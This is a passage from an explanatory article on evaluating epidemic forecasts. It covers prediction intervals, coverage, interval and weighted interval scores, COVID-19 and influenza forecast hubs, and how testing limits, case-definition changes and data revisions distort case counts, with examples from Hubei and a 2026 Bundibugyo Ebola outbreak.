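which is the interval for the mean of a sample, like the band around 35 cases a day in the steady outbreak. A growing total has no constant mean, and a forecast needs a range for the future count. The logistic interval extends only about 25,000 cases on either side, while the curve typically missed the totals used to fit it by 1.94 million. Yet even a range of 1.96 RMSEs on either side would have reached only 8.9 million, or 9.2 million for the Gompertz. No correction to the formula would have rescued these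 forecasts, because the curves were the main problem.

The paper preferred a fourth method, ARIMA, which forecasts a series from its own recent values and errors. ARIMA forecast 10.40 million cases, with an interval of 10.26 to 10.70 million that did contain the official count. But the paper's stated reason for preferring ARIMA was weak. The paper compared an ARIMA RMSE of 0.20 with errors of about a million for the other models. An error of a fifth of a case is not believable for totals in the millions, so the 0.20 is almost certainly on a transformed scale as well. A naive baseline would also have worked. WHO counted 174,194 new cases in India in the week to 20 December, and continuing at that pace gives about 10.4 million by 4 January.

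### Why data inside a band prove little

Many papers shade a range around the fitted curve and point out that the data lie inside it. A range from zero to the whole population would contain the data too, whatever the curve. And when the range comes from the same data, a poor fit produces larger residuals and therefore a wider range. The Bundibugyo curves show how well this protects a bad model:

| Curve | 95% prediction range, at its narrowest | Largest miss | Tabulated totals inside |
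|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ±282 | 210 | 13 of 13 |
| Logistic | ±127 | 90 | 13 of 13 |
| Gompertz | ±77 | 57 | 13 of 13 |

The exponential passes as easily as the Gompertz because its range is more than three times as wide as the Gompertz's. Even a flat line at 839 cases passes, because its RMSE is 658 and a range of twice that on either side runs from below zero to 2,155 cases.

No curve can do very badly on this test, because at least three-quarters of the data must lie within two RMSEs of any curve. If more than a quarter of the residuals were larger in magnitude than twice the RMSE, each of their squares would be more than four times the average squared residual. Together, those squares would exceed the sum of all the squared residuals, which is impossible.

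The Gompertz curve's 95 per cent confidence band, by contrast, contains only six of the 13 totals. That is not a sound reason to reject the curve, because the band is not a range for individual counts. A test needs counts that were not used to calculate the range, and it must take the range's width into account.

### Bands for single dates and for whole curves

The ranges so far are pointwise: the 95 per cent applies to each date separately. The chance that a whole series stays inside is lower. If each of 20 weekly counts had an independent 95 per cent chance of falling inside its interval, the chance that all 20 did would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Errors that carry over from week to week raise this figure, but it generally stays below 95 per cent.

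Under the linear approximation, a standard way to make the confidence band cover the entire average curve is to multiply the standard error by a larger number. With three parameters and 21 observations, the multiplier rises from 2.10 to 3.08, which widens the Gompertz band at report 61 from ±52 to ±76. The probability of covering the entire curve should then be at least 95 per cent, provided that the curve has the right form and the errors meet the assumptions.

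Pointwise ranges are especially misleading for peaks. For example, a forecast might consist of 20 equally likely outbreaks, each peaking in a different week of a 20-week period, with 100 new cases in the peak week and 20 in every other week. In any given week, 19 of the 20 outbreaks have 20 cases, so the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles are all 20 throughout. A hospital that plans for the top of this 80 per cent band will prepare for 20 cases a week, although every possible outbreak reaches 100.

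Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) show in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* that the standard date-by-date summary of simulated epidemics underestimates extremes and systematically suppresses critical information. One alternative is to rank whole curves by how central they are and draw a box plot whose inner region covers the most central curves from start to finish. Planners can also record each simulated curve's peak value and report the percentiles of those peaks.

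Finding the distribution of peaks requires the full set of simulated curves, which forecasters often don't share. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues point out in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* that in comparisons of several epidemic models, each team typically reports summary statistics for each time step. That distribution can't be recovered from those summaries, because they don't show which values in different weeks belong to the same curve.

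A pointwise range works for a question about a single date, such as how many cases a country will have confirmed by 14 January. It is not suitable for estimating how many beds a hospital will need in its worst week, because nobody knows in advance which week that will be.

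## Scoring intervals and comparing many forecasts

A single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster's 95 per cent prediction intervals, because even a perfect forecaster misses one time in twenty. The simplest test over many forecasts is coverage, the share of intervals that contained the count reported later. It should be close to 95 per cent for 95 per cent intervals and close to 50 per cent for 50 per cent intervals.

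### How many forecasts coverage needs

Suppose an analyst approves any forecaster whose 95 per cent intervals contain at least 18 of 20 independent counts. The analyst has a 92 per cent chance of approving a forecaster whose intervals contain 95 per cent of counts in the long run, and a 21 per cent chance of approving one whose intervals contain only 80 per cent.

With n independent forecasts and a true coverage of p, the observed coverage has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. Measuring a coverage of 95 per cent to within two percentage points takes about 456 forecasts. Collecting that many from one national series of weekly forecasts would take nearly nine years, and longer if the forecasts overlap. Large comparisons therefore pool many places, although forecasts for neighbouring places often miss at the same time and so are not independent.

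Some forecasts can be tested only once a year. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the season's overall peak fell within the range the agency had given in August 2025, while individual diseases differed from what its experts expected. The result for the overall peak is encouraging, but one success is limited evidence that the agency's ranges are reliable.

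Coverage also doesn't measure how wide the intervals are. A forecaster could get exactly 95 per cent coverage from worthless forecasts by giving a range from zero to the whole population in 19 weeks out of 20 and an impossible range in the twentieth.

### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain its use for epidemics. For an interval from l to u and an observed count y,

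IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

where α is the probability that the interval leaves out, 0.05 for a 95 per cent interval. The distance is zero if y is inside. Lower scores are better.

The Gompertz forecast for the Bundibugyo outbreak had a 95 per cent range of 3,049 to 4,110 cases. Scored against the 12,550 cases reported on 2 December 2026, it does as follows:

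1. The width is 4,110 − 3,049 = 1,061.
2. The count lies 12,550 − 4,110 = 8,440 above the range.
3. The penalty is 2/0.05 = 40 for each of those cases, or 337,600.
4. The score is 1,061 + 337,600 = 338,661.

This score is provisional because the forecast date, 14 January 2027, has not yet come. If the country keeps confirming about 62 cases a day, the total will be about 15,200 by then and the score about 445,000.

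A range three times as wide around the same midpoint, from 1,988 to 5,171, would have scored 298,343. The extra width adds 2,122 to the score but reduces the penalty by 42,440. If the count had been 3,500, the published range would have scored 1,061 and the wider one 3,183.

A forecaster who doesn't know the outcome has to balance these two risks. Raising the upper end by one case adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 40 if the count lands above the range. This is worthwhile as long as the probability of landing above exceeds 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. The best range therefore leaves a 2.5 per cent probability on each side, according to the forecaster's own beliefs, which makes it their 95 per cent interval. Statisticians call a score proper if no forecaster can expect to improve it by reporting something other than what they believe.

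The table shows how much the score worsens when an interval has the wrong width, using the steady outbreak from earlier sections, with 35 expected new cases a day and a daily scatter of 10. It assumes the scatter is normally distributed.

| Stated 95% range | Counts inside | Width | Average penalty | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 ± 9.8 | 67% | 19.6 | 69.2 | 88.8 |
| 35 ± 19.6 | 95% | 39.2 | 7.6 | 46.8 |
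| 35 ± 29.4 | 99.7% | 58.8 | 0.4 | 59.2 |

Making the interval too narrow nearly doubles the average score, and making it too wide raises the score by about a quarter. An overconfident forecast can still score best on a single day by chance. R-squared and NRMSE would be the same for all three forecasts, because they use only the central value, which is 35 in each.

### The weighted interval score

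One interval describes only part of a forecast, so forecasters often publish several, together with a median. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines them:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

where m is the median, K the number of intervals and ISₖ the interval score of the k-th one. The weight αₖ/2 cancels the 2/αₖ in the penalty, so a case outside any interval costs 1 before the final division. It also means that the width of a 95 per cent interval counts for much less than the width of a 50 per cent interval.

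The Gompertz forecast has one interval and a central value of 3,508, which can stand in for the median. Against the December count, half the absolute error is 4,521 and the weighted interval term is 0.025 × 338,661 = 8,467. Dividing their sum by 1.5 gives a weighted interval score (WIS) of about 8,658 cases. For a forecast with no stated uncertainty, the WIS is the absolute error. The constant-increase scenario gave 10,839 cases for January and no range, so it would score 1,711, far better than the Gompertz.

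*EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, calls the WIS the "de facto standard" in epidemiological forecasting. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for a median and 11 intervals in each forecast of deaths. With that many intervals, the WIS is close to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between the whole predicted distribution and the observed count.

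The WIS also splits into a measure of interval width and separate penalties for forecasts that were too high or too low. Bracher and colleagues used this split to compare two models' one-week-ahead influenza forecasts for the US in 2016–17. The models' intervals had similar average widths, but one model had larger penalties for misses and a worse WIS. The better model's 80 per cent intervals contained every observation, so narrowing them would probably have improved its score.

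Coverage can rank the same models quite differently. In the COVID-19 fits by Liyanage and colleagues, a transmission model had the highest coverage of the five models' 95 per cent intervals, 98 per cent, and the worst WIS, 616. The Gompertz had a coverage of 93 per cent and the best WIS, 294. (They scored both on the data used for fitting, so neither figure measures forecasting.)

### Large places, small places and logarithms

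The WIS is measured in cases, so an average over many places depends mostly on the largest ones and on the weeks around a peak. Using European COVID-19 data, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, estimated that the WIS for cases two weeks ahead rose roughly as the median forecast to the power 0.88. A country with a median forecast 100 times as high would then have a WIS about 57 times as high.

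Scoring in cases also penalises overestimates of the growth rate more than equal underestimates. Suppose an outbreak has 100 new cases a day and grows by 0.03 per day, reaching 232 after four weeks. A forecaster who assumes 0.01 predicts 132 and misses by 99. One who assumes 0.05 predicts 406 and misses by 174. Both had the growth rate wrong by 0.02, but the overestimate produced an error about 1.75 times as large.

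Bosse and colleagues therefore propose taking logarithms of the forecasts and counts before calculating the WIS. Both forecasters then have the same error, 0.56. If the scatter of counts is proportional to their size, a perfect forecaster also gets about the same score in a small country as in a large one.

They tested the change to a logarithmic scale on forecasts of cases and deaths by seven models in 32 European countries over 92 weeks, from March 2021 to December 2022. For a single forecast date and place, the models' ranking mostly stayed the same, but their relative scores changed considerably when averaged over many dates and places. The logarithmic scale penalised forecasts more for missing the start of a rise and less for overshooting after a peak. The combined forecast of all the teams ranked first on both scales.

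Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count, which is the usual remedy. A much smaller constant, such as 0.001, would have given the smallest countries the most weight. Taking the logarithm of the score instead of the counts makes the score improper and rewards forecasters for intervals that are slightly too narrow.

Whether small places should count equally depends on the purpose. Bracher and colleagues argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur deserves a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. For a national planner, that is hard to dispute. But an official who wants early warning cares most about the weeks when numbers are still low, and those weeks contribute little to the ordinary WIS. Publishing both scores takes little extra work.

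### What the COVID-19 forecasts achieved

A forecast hub collects predictions from many teams every week in a common format, before the counts are known. It then publishes a combined forecast, or ensemble. For COVID-19 cases in the US, this was usually the median of the teams' predictions at each probability level.

Teams join late, skip weeks and leave out places, so hubs compare them with a relative WIS:

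1. For each pair of models, take only the forecasts that both made and divide one average WIS by the other.
2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios.
3. Divide by the result for a naive baseline, which then scores exactly 1.

In the US hub, the baseline's median repeated the latest weekly count, and past week-to-week changes determined the width of its intervals.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models of weekly deaths in 55 US locations over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Eighteen of them, including the ensemble, beat the baseline. A few of their results for the 50 states show why coverage and WIS belong together:

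| Model | 95% interval coverage | 50% interval coverage | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 52% | 22% | 0.75 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 91% | 70% | 0.83 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |

The second model's intervals were much too narrow, but its forecasts were accurate enough to beat the baseline comfortably. The last model had nearly the same coverage as the baseline but more than three times its WIS, probably because a few of its forecasts were very far off.

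The ensemble was the only model to rank in the better half more than 75 per cent of the time, although it made the best forecast less often than any other model. It tended to predict too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling. Across the teams that covered all 50 states, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead.

Cases were harder to forecast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts by 26 models over about 73 weeks, for the country, its states and more than 3,000 counties. Only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline at state level. The abstract says that most case forecasts beat it, but the state results do not support this. Coverage of the 95 per cent intervals fell below 50 per cent while cases were growing in the winter of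 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves.

CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set of forecasts it posted, the reported counts fell outside the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals in most places at every horizon. Forecasters of deaths had an early signal that case forecasters lacked, because cases rise before deaths do and most death models used case counts.

### Influenza and newer evaluations

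FluSight, CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, also had a strong ensemble and uneven individual models. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second, while the ensemble ranked second and then fifth. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that the ensemble was among the top forecasts every year and that no type of model was consistently best. Teams with more years in the challenge tended to forecast more accurately.

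Even good forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend. In New Zealand, researchers issued 28-day forecasts of COVID-19, influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) in 20 weekly rounds between May and September 2025. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) found that the CRPS rose with the forecast horizon for most of the series.

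AI-based forecasters have had mixed results. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) tested a neural network trained to respect the equations of a transmission model. In simulated forecasts of Italy's 2023–24 season, it usually ranked above the bottom three models in the country's forecasting challenge. This is a modest result, especially since the test was run after the season ended.

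Influpaint, described in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), forecasts influenza by adapting a technique for filling in missing parts of images. It competed in FluSight in real time. In 2023–24 it ranked 24th of 27 on average WIS, and its 90 per cent intervals contained only 72 per cent of the counts, but it ranked first of 36 the following year.

### An AI system against the combined forecast

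The most prominent AI result came from Google. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a large language model repeatedly rewrites a forecasting program. The system scores each version and selects which to develop further. They tested it on COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season, up to three weeks ahead. Its average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the CDC ensemble.

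The test took place after the season, with data available in May 2025, whereas the teams behind the ensemble had worked with the counts published at the time, many of which hospitals and states later corrected. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained the forecasts from Google's researchers and grouped them by how much the latest count available at the time of the forecast later changed. A relative WIS below 1 means the AI system did better than the ensemble.

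| Later change in the latest count | Relative WIS |
|---|---|
| up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| more than 25% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 0.89 |

The AI system and the ensemble scored equally well where the data had hardly changed. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, accounted for 20 per cent of the AI system's lead. Bracher and Funk conclude that the corrected data explain almost all of this lead. The table can't prove this, because states with few corrections may differ from the others in ways that also affect the scores, but it is hard to see another explanation that fits as well. Matching the ensemble was still a considerable achievement for software written by an AI system.

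Google then entered a revised version in the hubs for the 2025–26 season, submitting forecasts before the counts were known. According to Bracher and Funk, it topped the leader boards for all three diseases it covered. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier test, because the forecasts could not have used later corrections to the counts. But it covers only one season, and rankings often change from year to year.

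### Objections to the WIS

An average WIS, like an RMSE, means little to readers who don't know how large the counts are. Dividing it by a baseline model's average WIS helps, but baselines differ. The US hub's baseline repeats the latest count, while *EpiFlow* uses an ARIMA model, so a relative WIS of 0.9 in one comparison doesn't mean the same as 0.9 in the other. A relative WIS below 1 also shows only that a model beat the baseline, which may have been poor.

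Rankings depend on which forecasts the teams submitted. In 2024–25, Influpaint ranked first on average WIS but 11th on relative WIS. If every team had forecast the same places and weeks, the pairwise comparisons used for relative WIS would have ranked the models in the same order as average WIS, so the difference probably comes from missing forecasts. Relative WIS stops a model from gaining just by skipping difficult weeks, but it can't show how the model would have done in them. The best model of COVID-19 cases in the evaluation by Lopez and colleagues stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

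Proper scores can disagree about which forecast is better. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The logarithmic score, which uses only the probability given to the observed value, slightly favours the first because its wider spread makes 190 less improbable. The WIS favours the second, scoring it 88.9 against 105.3 for the first, because its predictions are closer to 190. These WIS values come from the paper's *Correction* (2022).

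If these were forecasts of hospital beds, preparing for the 95th percentile would mean 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second. Both are far too few, but the second forecast is more useful. The logarithmic score may still suit situations where a single badly wrong forecast would do great harm, because it penalises such forecasts more heavily.

Neither score measures how much a forecast improves a decision. Suppose that, for a hospital, being one bed short is nine times as bad as having one bed empty. By the same reasoning as for the upper end of an interval, the hospital should prepare enough beds to leave a 10 per cent chance of a shortage. It then needs only the forecast's 90th percentile, but the WIS averages the errors at that level with those at all the others, so a model with a worse WIS could be better for this hospital.

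Decision-makers also want to know when a trend will turn. In the US case forecasts, models predicted an increase most often around peaks, just as the rise was ending. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasts only at turning points could reward models that regularly predict extreme changes. For example, a model that forecast a surge every week would score well if researchers evaluated it only in the weeks when surges began.

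## Changes in testing, case definitions and later corrections

All the scores so far are calculated as if the reported count were correct. But an infection is counted only if someone tests the patient, the result meets the case definition in force and the report arrives in time. If any of these conditions changes during an outbreak, the plotted count changes shape for reasons unrelated to the virus, and a growth curve may fit the new shape very well.

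### When the laboratory sets the pace

Suppose a district has 100 new infections in the first week, and the number doubles every week. Everyone infected asks for a test, and so do 100 people a week with other illnesses. The laboratory can run only 200 tests a week, so it picks people at random and turns the rest away.

| Week | New infections | New confirmed cases | Share of tests positive | Running total |
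|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 | 67% | 233 |
| 4 | 800 | 178 | 89% | 571 |
| 6 | 3,200 | 194 | 97% | 953 |
| 8 | 12,800 | 198 | 99% | 1,349 |

A straight line fitted to all eight running totals has an R-squared of 0.997, but it reflects the laboratory's capacity rather than the spread of infection. By the end of week 8 the district has had 25,500 infections, of which the laboratory has confirmed about 5 per cent.

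Testing the line on later data would not reveal the problem. The line forecasts a total of 1,503 for week 9, which is within 3 per cent of the 1,548 the laboratory reports, although infections have doubled again.

The machine that Congolese Ebola surveillance mainly relies on could not detect Bundibugyo virus, so the first samples came back negative on 30 April, according to NPR's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026). After more specialised tests found the virus, the running total rose from 8 at report 1 to 51 at report 5. Mwenebitu and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 1.5 days for that interval and warn against treating it as the speed of transmission. Such a speed would be implausible for a disease that takes 2 to 21 days to appear, and laboratories were more likely catching up with older infections.

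By 20 June the country had four working laboratories, two of which could process nearly 1,000 samples a day, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). That month WHO reported 220 more confirmed cases than in its previous notice and attributed part of the increase to a backlog of samples. An analyst would need the dates of those samples to assign the cases to the correct weeks.

### Hubei's new definition

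Hubei's daily count of new COVID-19 cases jumped on 12 February 2020, when the province changed its case definition to include clinically diagnosed patients, whose CT scans showed pneumonia but who did not need a positive test for the virus. It reported 14,840 new cases that day, 13,332 of them clinically diagnosed, which brought its total to 48,206, according to Xinhua's *China's Hubei reports jump in new cases of COVID-19* (2020).

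For consistency, WHO (2020) kept counting only laboratory-confirmed cases, and it asked China when the patients without laboratory confirmation had fallen ill. CIDRAP's *China reports gush of retrospective COVID-19 cases* shows that, on this narrower count, new daily cases nationwide fell from 2,015 to 1,820. Under the broader definition, the same day had by far the highest count of the outbreak.

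The total kept changing afterwards. A day later, Hubei removed 1,043 cases after checking its records, according to the National Health Commission's *Feb 14* (2020) briefing. That left 51,986 cases, which WHO (2020) divided into 36,602 laboratory-confirmed and 15,384 clinically diagnosed. The province first reported 349 new cases for 19 February because it had subtracted 279 clinically diagnosed patients who tested negative, according to the National Health Commission's *Feb 20* (2020) briefing. It soon raised the figure to 775, according to CGTN's *Hubei revises February 19 new confirmed coronavirus cases to 775* (2020).

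China used seven versions of its case definition between 15 January and 3 March. In *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimated that three of the changes raised the share of infections that doctors detected by factors of 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2. They calculated that China would have confirmed about 232,000 cases by 20 February, instead of 55,508, if the fifth version had been in force throughout and there had been enough tests.

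Widening the case definition makes an epidemic appear to grow faster. If the share of infections detected rises by a factor f over T days, the growth rate of the case count is too high by ln(f)/T. A sevenfold rise over four weeks adds 0.07 per day. Tsang and colleagues found a difference of that size in Wuhan before 23 January, with an estimated growth rate of 0.15 per day without adjusting for the changes in definition and 0.08 after adjusting. The adjustment lengthened the doubling time from 4.5 to 8.7 days. This error may not lower R-squared, because an exponential curve still fits perfectly if the share detected also rises exponentially.

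The corrected figure of 232,000 cases is uncertain, with an interval from 161,000 to 359,000. The model also assumes exponential growth with a single change in growth rate on 23 January, so some of the jumps it attributes to changes in case definitions may have had other causes, such as more testing.

Case definitions also differ between countries. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* found that 92 per cent of the countries deviated from WHO's definitions, and that 32 per cent accepted criteria other than laboratory tests for confirmed cases. Final epidemic sizes fitted to data from two countries may therefore measure different things.

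### Splitting the series

Català, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical model for short-time prediction of COVID-19 spreading*, handled the break in Hubei by fitting one Gompertz curve to the totals before the change and another to those after it. Both R-squared values were close to 1 for the totals but only 0.65 and 0.72 for new cases, compared with 0.94 for single curves in the provinces of Guangdong and Henan. The second Hubei curve ran until early March, so it also covered the later corrections and a further definition that dropped the clinically diagnosed category, which may explain part of the difference.

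Splitting a series almost always improves the overall fit, because two Gompertz curves have six parameters instead of three. With 21 observations, the AICc penalty would rise from 10.5 to 22.6 points, and it would rise further if the analyst also chose the break date by looking at the fit.

An overall R-squared also counts the jump between the curves as variation they explain. Suppose a district reports about 100 new cases a day for ten days, changes its definition, and then reports about 400 a day for ten days, with a daily scatter of 20 throughout. Two flat lines, at 100 and 400, have an R-squared of zero on each half but 0.98 over the whole series, entirely because the definition changed. A split is reasonable when the authorities announced a change on that date, as in Hubei, but each part then needs its own score.

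Other researchers stopped their analysis before the change or adjusted for it by hand. *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China* sets a special reporting value for Wuhan on 13 February and notes that the model then simulates the surge well. This match is not evidence for the model, because the researchers built the surge into it.

Català and colleagues are less concerned about the effect of such changes on their forecasts, writing that the variation "fades away". Their forecasts used only the last 15 days of data, so counts made under the old definition do eventually drop out, but until then the fit mixes two definitions. Their test on past data also suggests that the ranges were generally too narrow. The 99 per cent ranges contained the reported total about 90 per cent of the time one day ahead and about 60 per cent of the time five days ahead.

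### Weekday patterns and smoothing

Many laboratories and offices report fewer cases at weekends, so analysts often replace each daily count with a seven-day average. Averaging improves the scores even if the curve stays the same.

Suppose the expected number of new cases rises by one a day for 60 days, from 41 to 100. Reported cases are 10 above this line on weekdays and 25 below it at weekends, plus a random scatter of 15. The table gives the true line's scores against both versions of the data.

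| | Daily counts | Seven-day averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 21.8 | 5.7 |
| NRMSE (divided by the mean) | 31% | 8% |
| R-squared | 0.39 | 0.88 |

A seven-day average removes the weekday pattern and six-sevenths of the variance due to chance. Even a curve with the wrong shape would usually score better against the averaged data, because averaging removes most of the noise but leaves most of the curve's own error.

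Neighbouring seven-day averages share six of their days, so their errors have a correlation of 0.86 even if the daily errors are independent. As with running totals, this makes the usual margins of error too narrow. An average of the last seven days also lags behind the outbreak. If cases double every week, it is about 24 per cent below the current daily level. Weekly totals that don't overlap avoid the shared days, and Lopez and colleagues used such totals, from Sunday to Saturday, to score the US case forecasts.

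### Late reports and false peaks

When authorities group cases by the date people fell ill, the most recent counts are incomplete. In the next example, the outbreak grows by half every week, but many recent cases have yet to reach the authorities.

| Week of falling ill | Cases eventually reported | Share reported so far | Cases reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 100% | 150 |
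| 3 | 225 | 95% | 214 |
| 4 | 338 | 75% | 253 |
| 5 | 506 | 35% | 177 |

The counts available in week 5 seem to show a peak in week 4. A logistic or Gompertz curve would fit this false peak and forecast a small final size.

Counts arranged by reporting date don't have this gap, but they are distorted if the delay between illness and reporting changes. In Wuhan the median time from falling ill to diagnosis fell from 20 days to 3 during the epidemic, according to *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 outbreaks in Wuhan, China*. If the delay shrinks by that much over 30 days of reporting, the reports include everyone who fell ill over 47 days. Even if the same number of people fall ill every day, the average daily count is 57 per cent higher than that number.

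Real-time data can also fail to show a peak. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* reports the largest disagreements near the peaks in hospitalisations, where real-time estimates suggested activity was still increasing.

One remedy is to predict the corrections. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses past revisions to estimate a range for the final value of a recent count. Forecasters can use it only if they have saved earlier versions of the data.

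### First and final versions

A forecast's score depends on which version of the count it is compared with. A forecast of 700 new cases in Hubei for 19 February would have been twice the first published figure of 349, but 10 per cent below the revised figure of 775. The first version is the right target for predicting what officials will announce, and the final version is better for predicting the outbreak itself. In either case, the forecaster must use only data available on the day of the forecast. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* warns that finalised data give a "best case" result, and recommends that researchers state the delays and how much the data were revised.

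Revisions affect a comparison most when only one model has the revised data. When researchers compared Google's AI system with the CDC ensemble, only Google's system had the corrected hospital data. Bracher and Funk found that in the nine combinations of state and week with the largest corrections, its average WIS was 88, against 189 for the ensemble. Forecasts from a single date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28 per cent of its total lead. Data from the holiday season are especially prone to revision.

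Rankings change less when no forecaster has this advantage. Lopez and colleagues repeated part of their analysis without the weeks whose counts later changed and got essentially the same results. *Flusion* (2024), which compares versions of an influenza model, left out forecasts made when the latest count later changed by 10 or more admissions, and its main conclusions held. Revisions could still have made all these forecasts less accurate, which a ranking would not show.

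The Bundibugyo curves are based on 21 totals, each taken as printed in that day's report. Mwenebitu and colleagues had no log of revisions and did not carry later corrections back to earlier dates. Their series never falls, partly because the gaps between the chosen reports hide corrections such as the removal of 25 cases on 30 May.

The reconciliation of 22 July was a much larger correction and may have added roughly 540 cases. If all of them belonged before 14 July, that day's total should have been about 2,610 instead of 2,073, and a curve that matched the published count would have been about a fifth too low. By comparison, the Gompertz curve's RMSE was only 34 cases. Refitting the curves properly would require the dates of the added cases.

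### What an analyst can check

The share of tests that come back positive can reveal a shortage of tests. In the district with 200 tests a week, it rises from 50 to 99 per cent while the case count looks steady. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, the 125 cases confirmed by 27 May 2026 came from 648 tested samples, a share of about 19 per cent if each person gave one sample. At the same rate, the 126 pending samples would have added about 24 cases. The share also depends on whom doctors choose to test, so it is easiest to interpret when that choice stays the same.

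Dates of symptom onset help when a case definition changes, because newly accepted cases can be counted on the days they began. For Hubei, this would have spread the 13,332 cases over earlier weeks instead of placing them all on one day. Counts for the last few days still need an allowance for late reports.

Deaths can serve as a second series, since they depend less on how many mild cases laboratories find. Mwenebitu and colleagues list them alongside the cases:

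| Reports | New cases per step of t | New deaths per step of t |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 | 33.6 | 11.0 |
| 40 to 50 | 41.0 | 20.1 |
| 50 to 61 | 49.5 | 27.6 |

In the Gompertz curve, new cases fall after report 43, but in July neither cases nor deaths were slowing. The deaths were a further warning, though not an independent one, because a death counts as confirmed only if the person tested positive. Deaths also come later than cases, so they partly reflect earlier growth. According to WHO's August and October notices, cases and deaths both rose by 51 per cent from 26 August to 6 October. Finding more mild cases would have raised the case count faster than the deaths, so it is unlikely to explain the increase.

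A second series, such as deaths, can need larger corrections than the case series. Wuhan's review in April 2020 raised the death toll by half but added only 325 cases, for a total of 50,333, according to Xinhua's *Full text of Wuhan's notification on revising numbers of confirmed COVID-19 cases* (2020).

Hospital admissions are another possible check when most patients reach a hospital. They would have been a poor check on the Bundibugyo outbreak in the autumn, because 264 of the 372 deaths reported in WHO's October notice occurred outside treatment centres.
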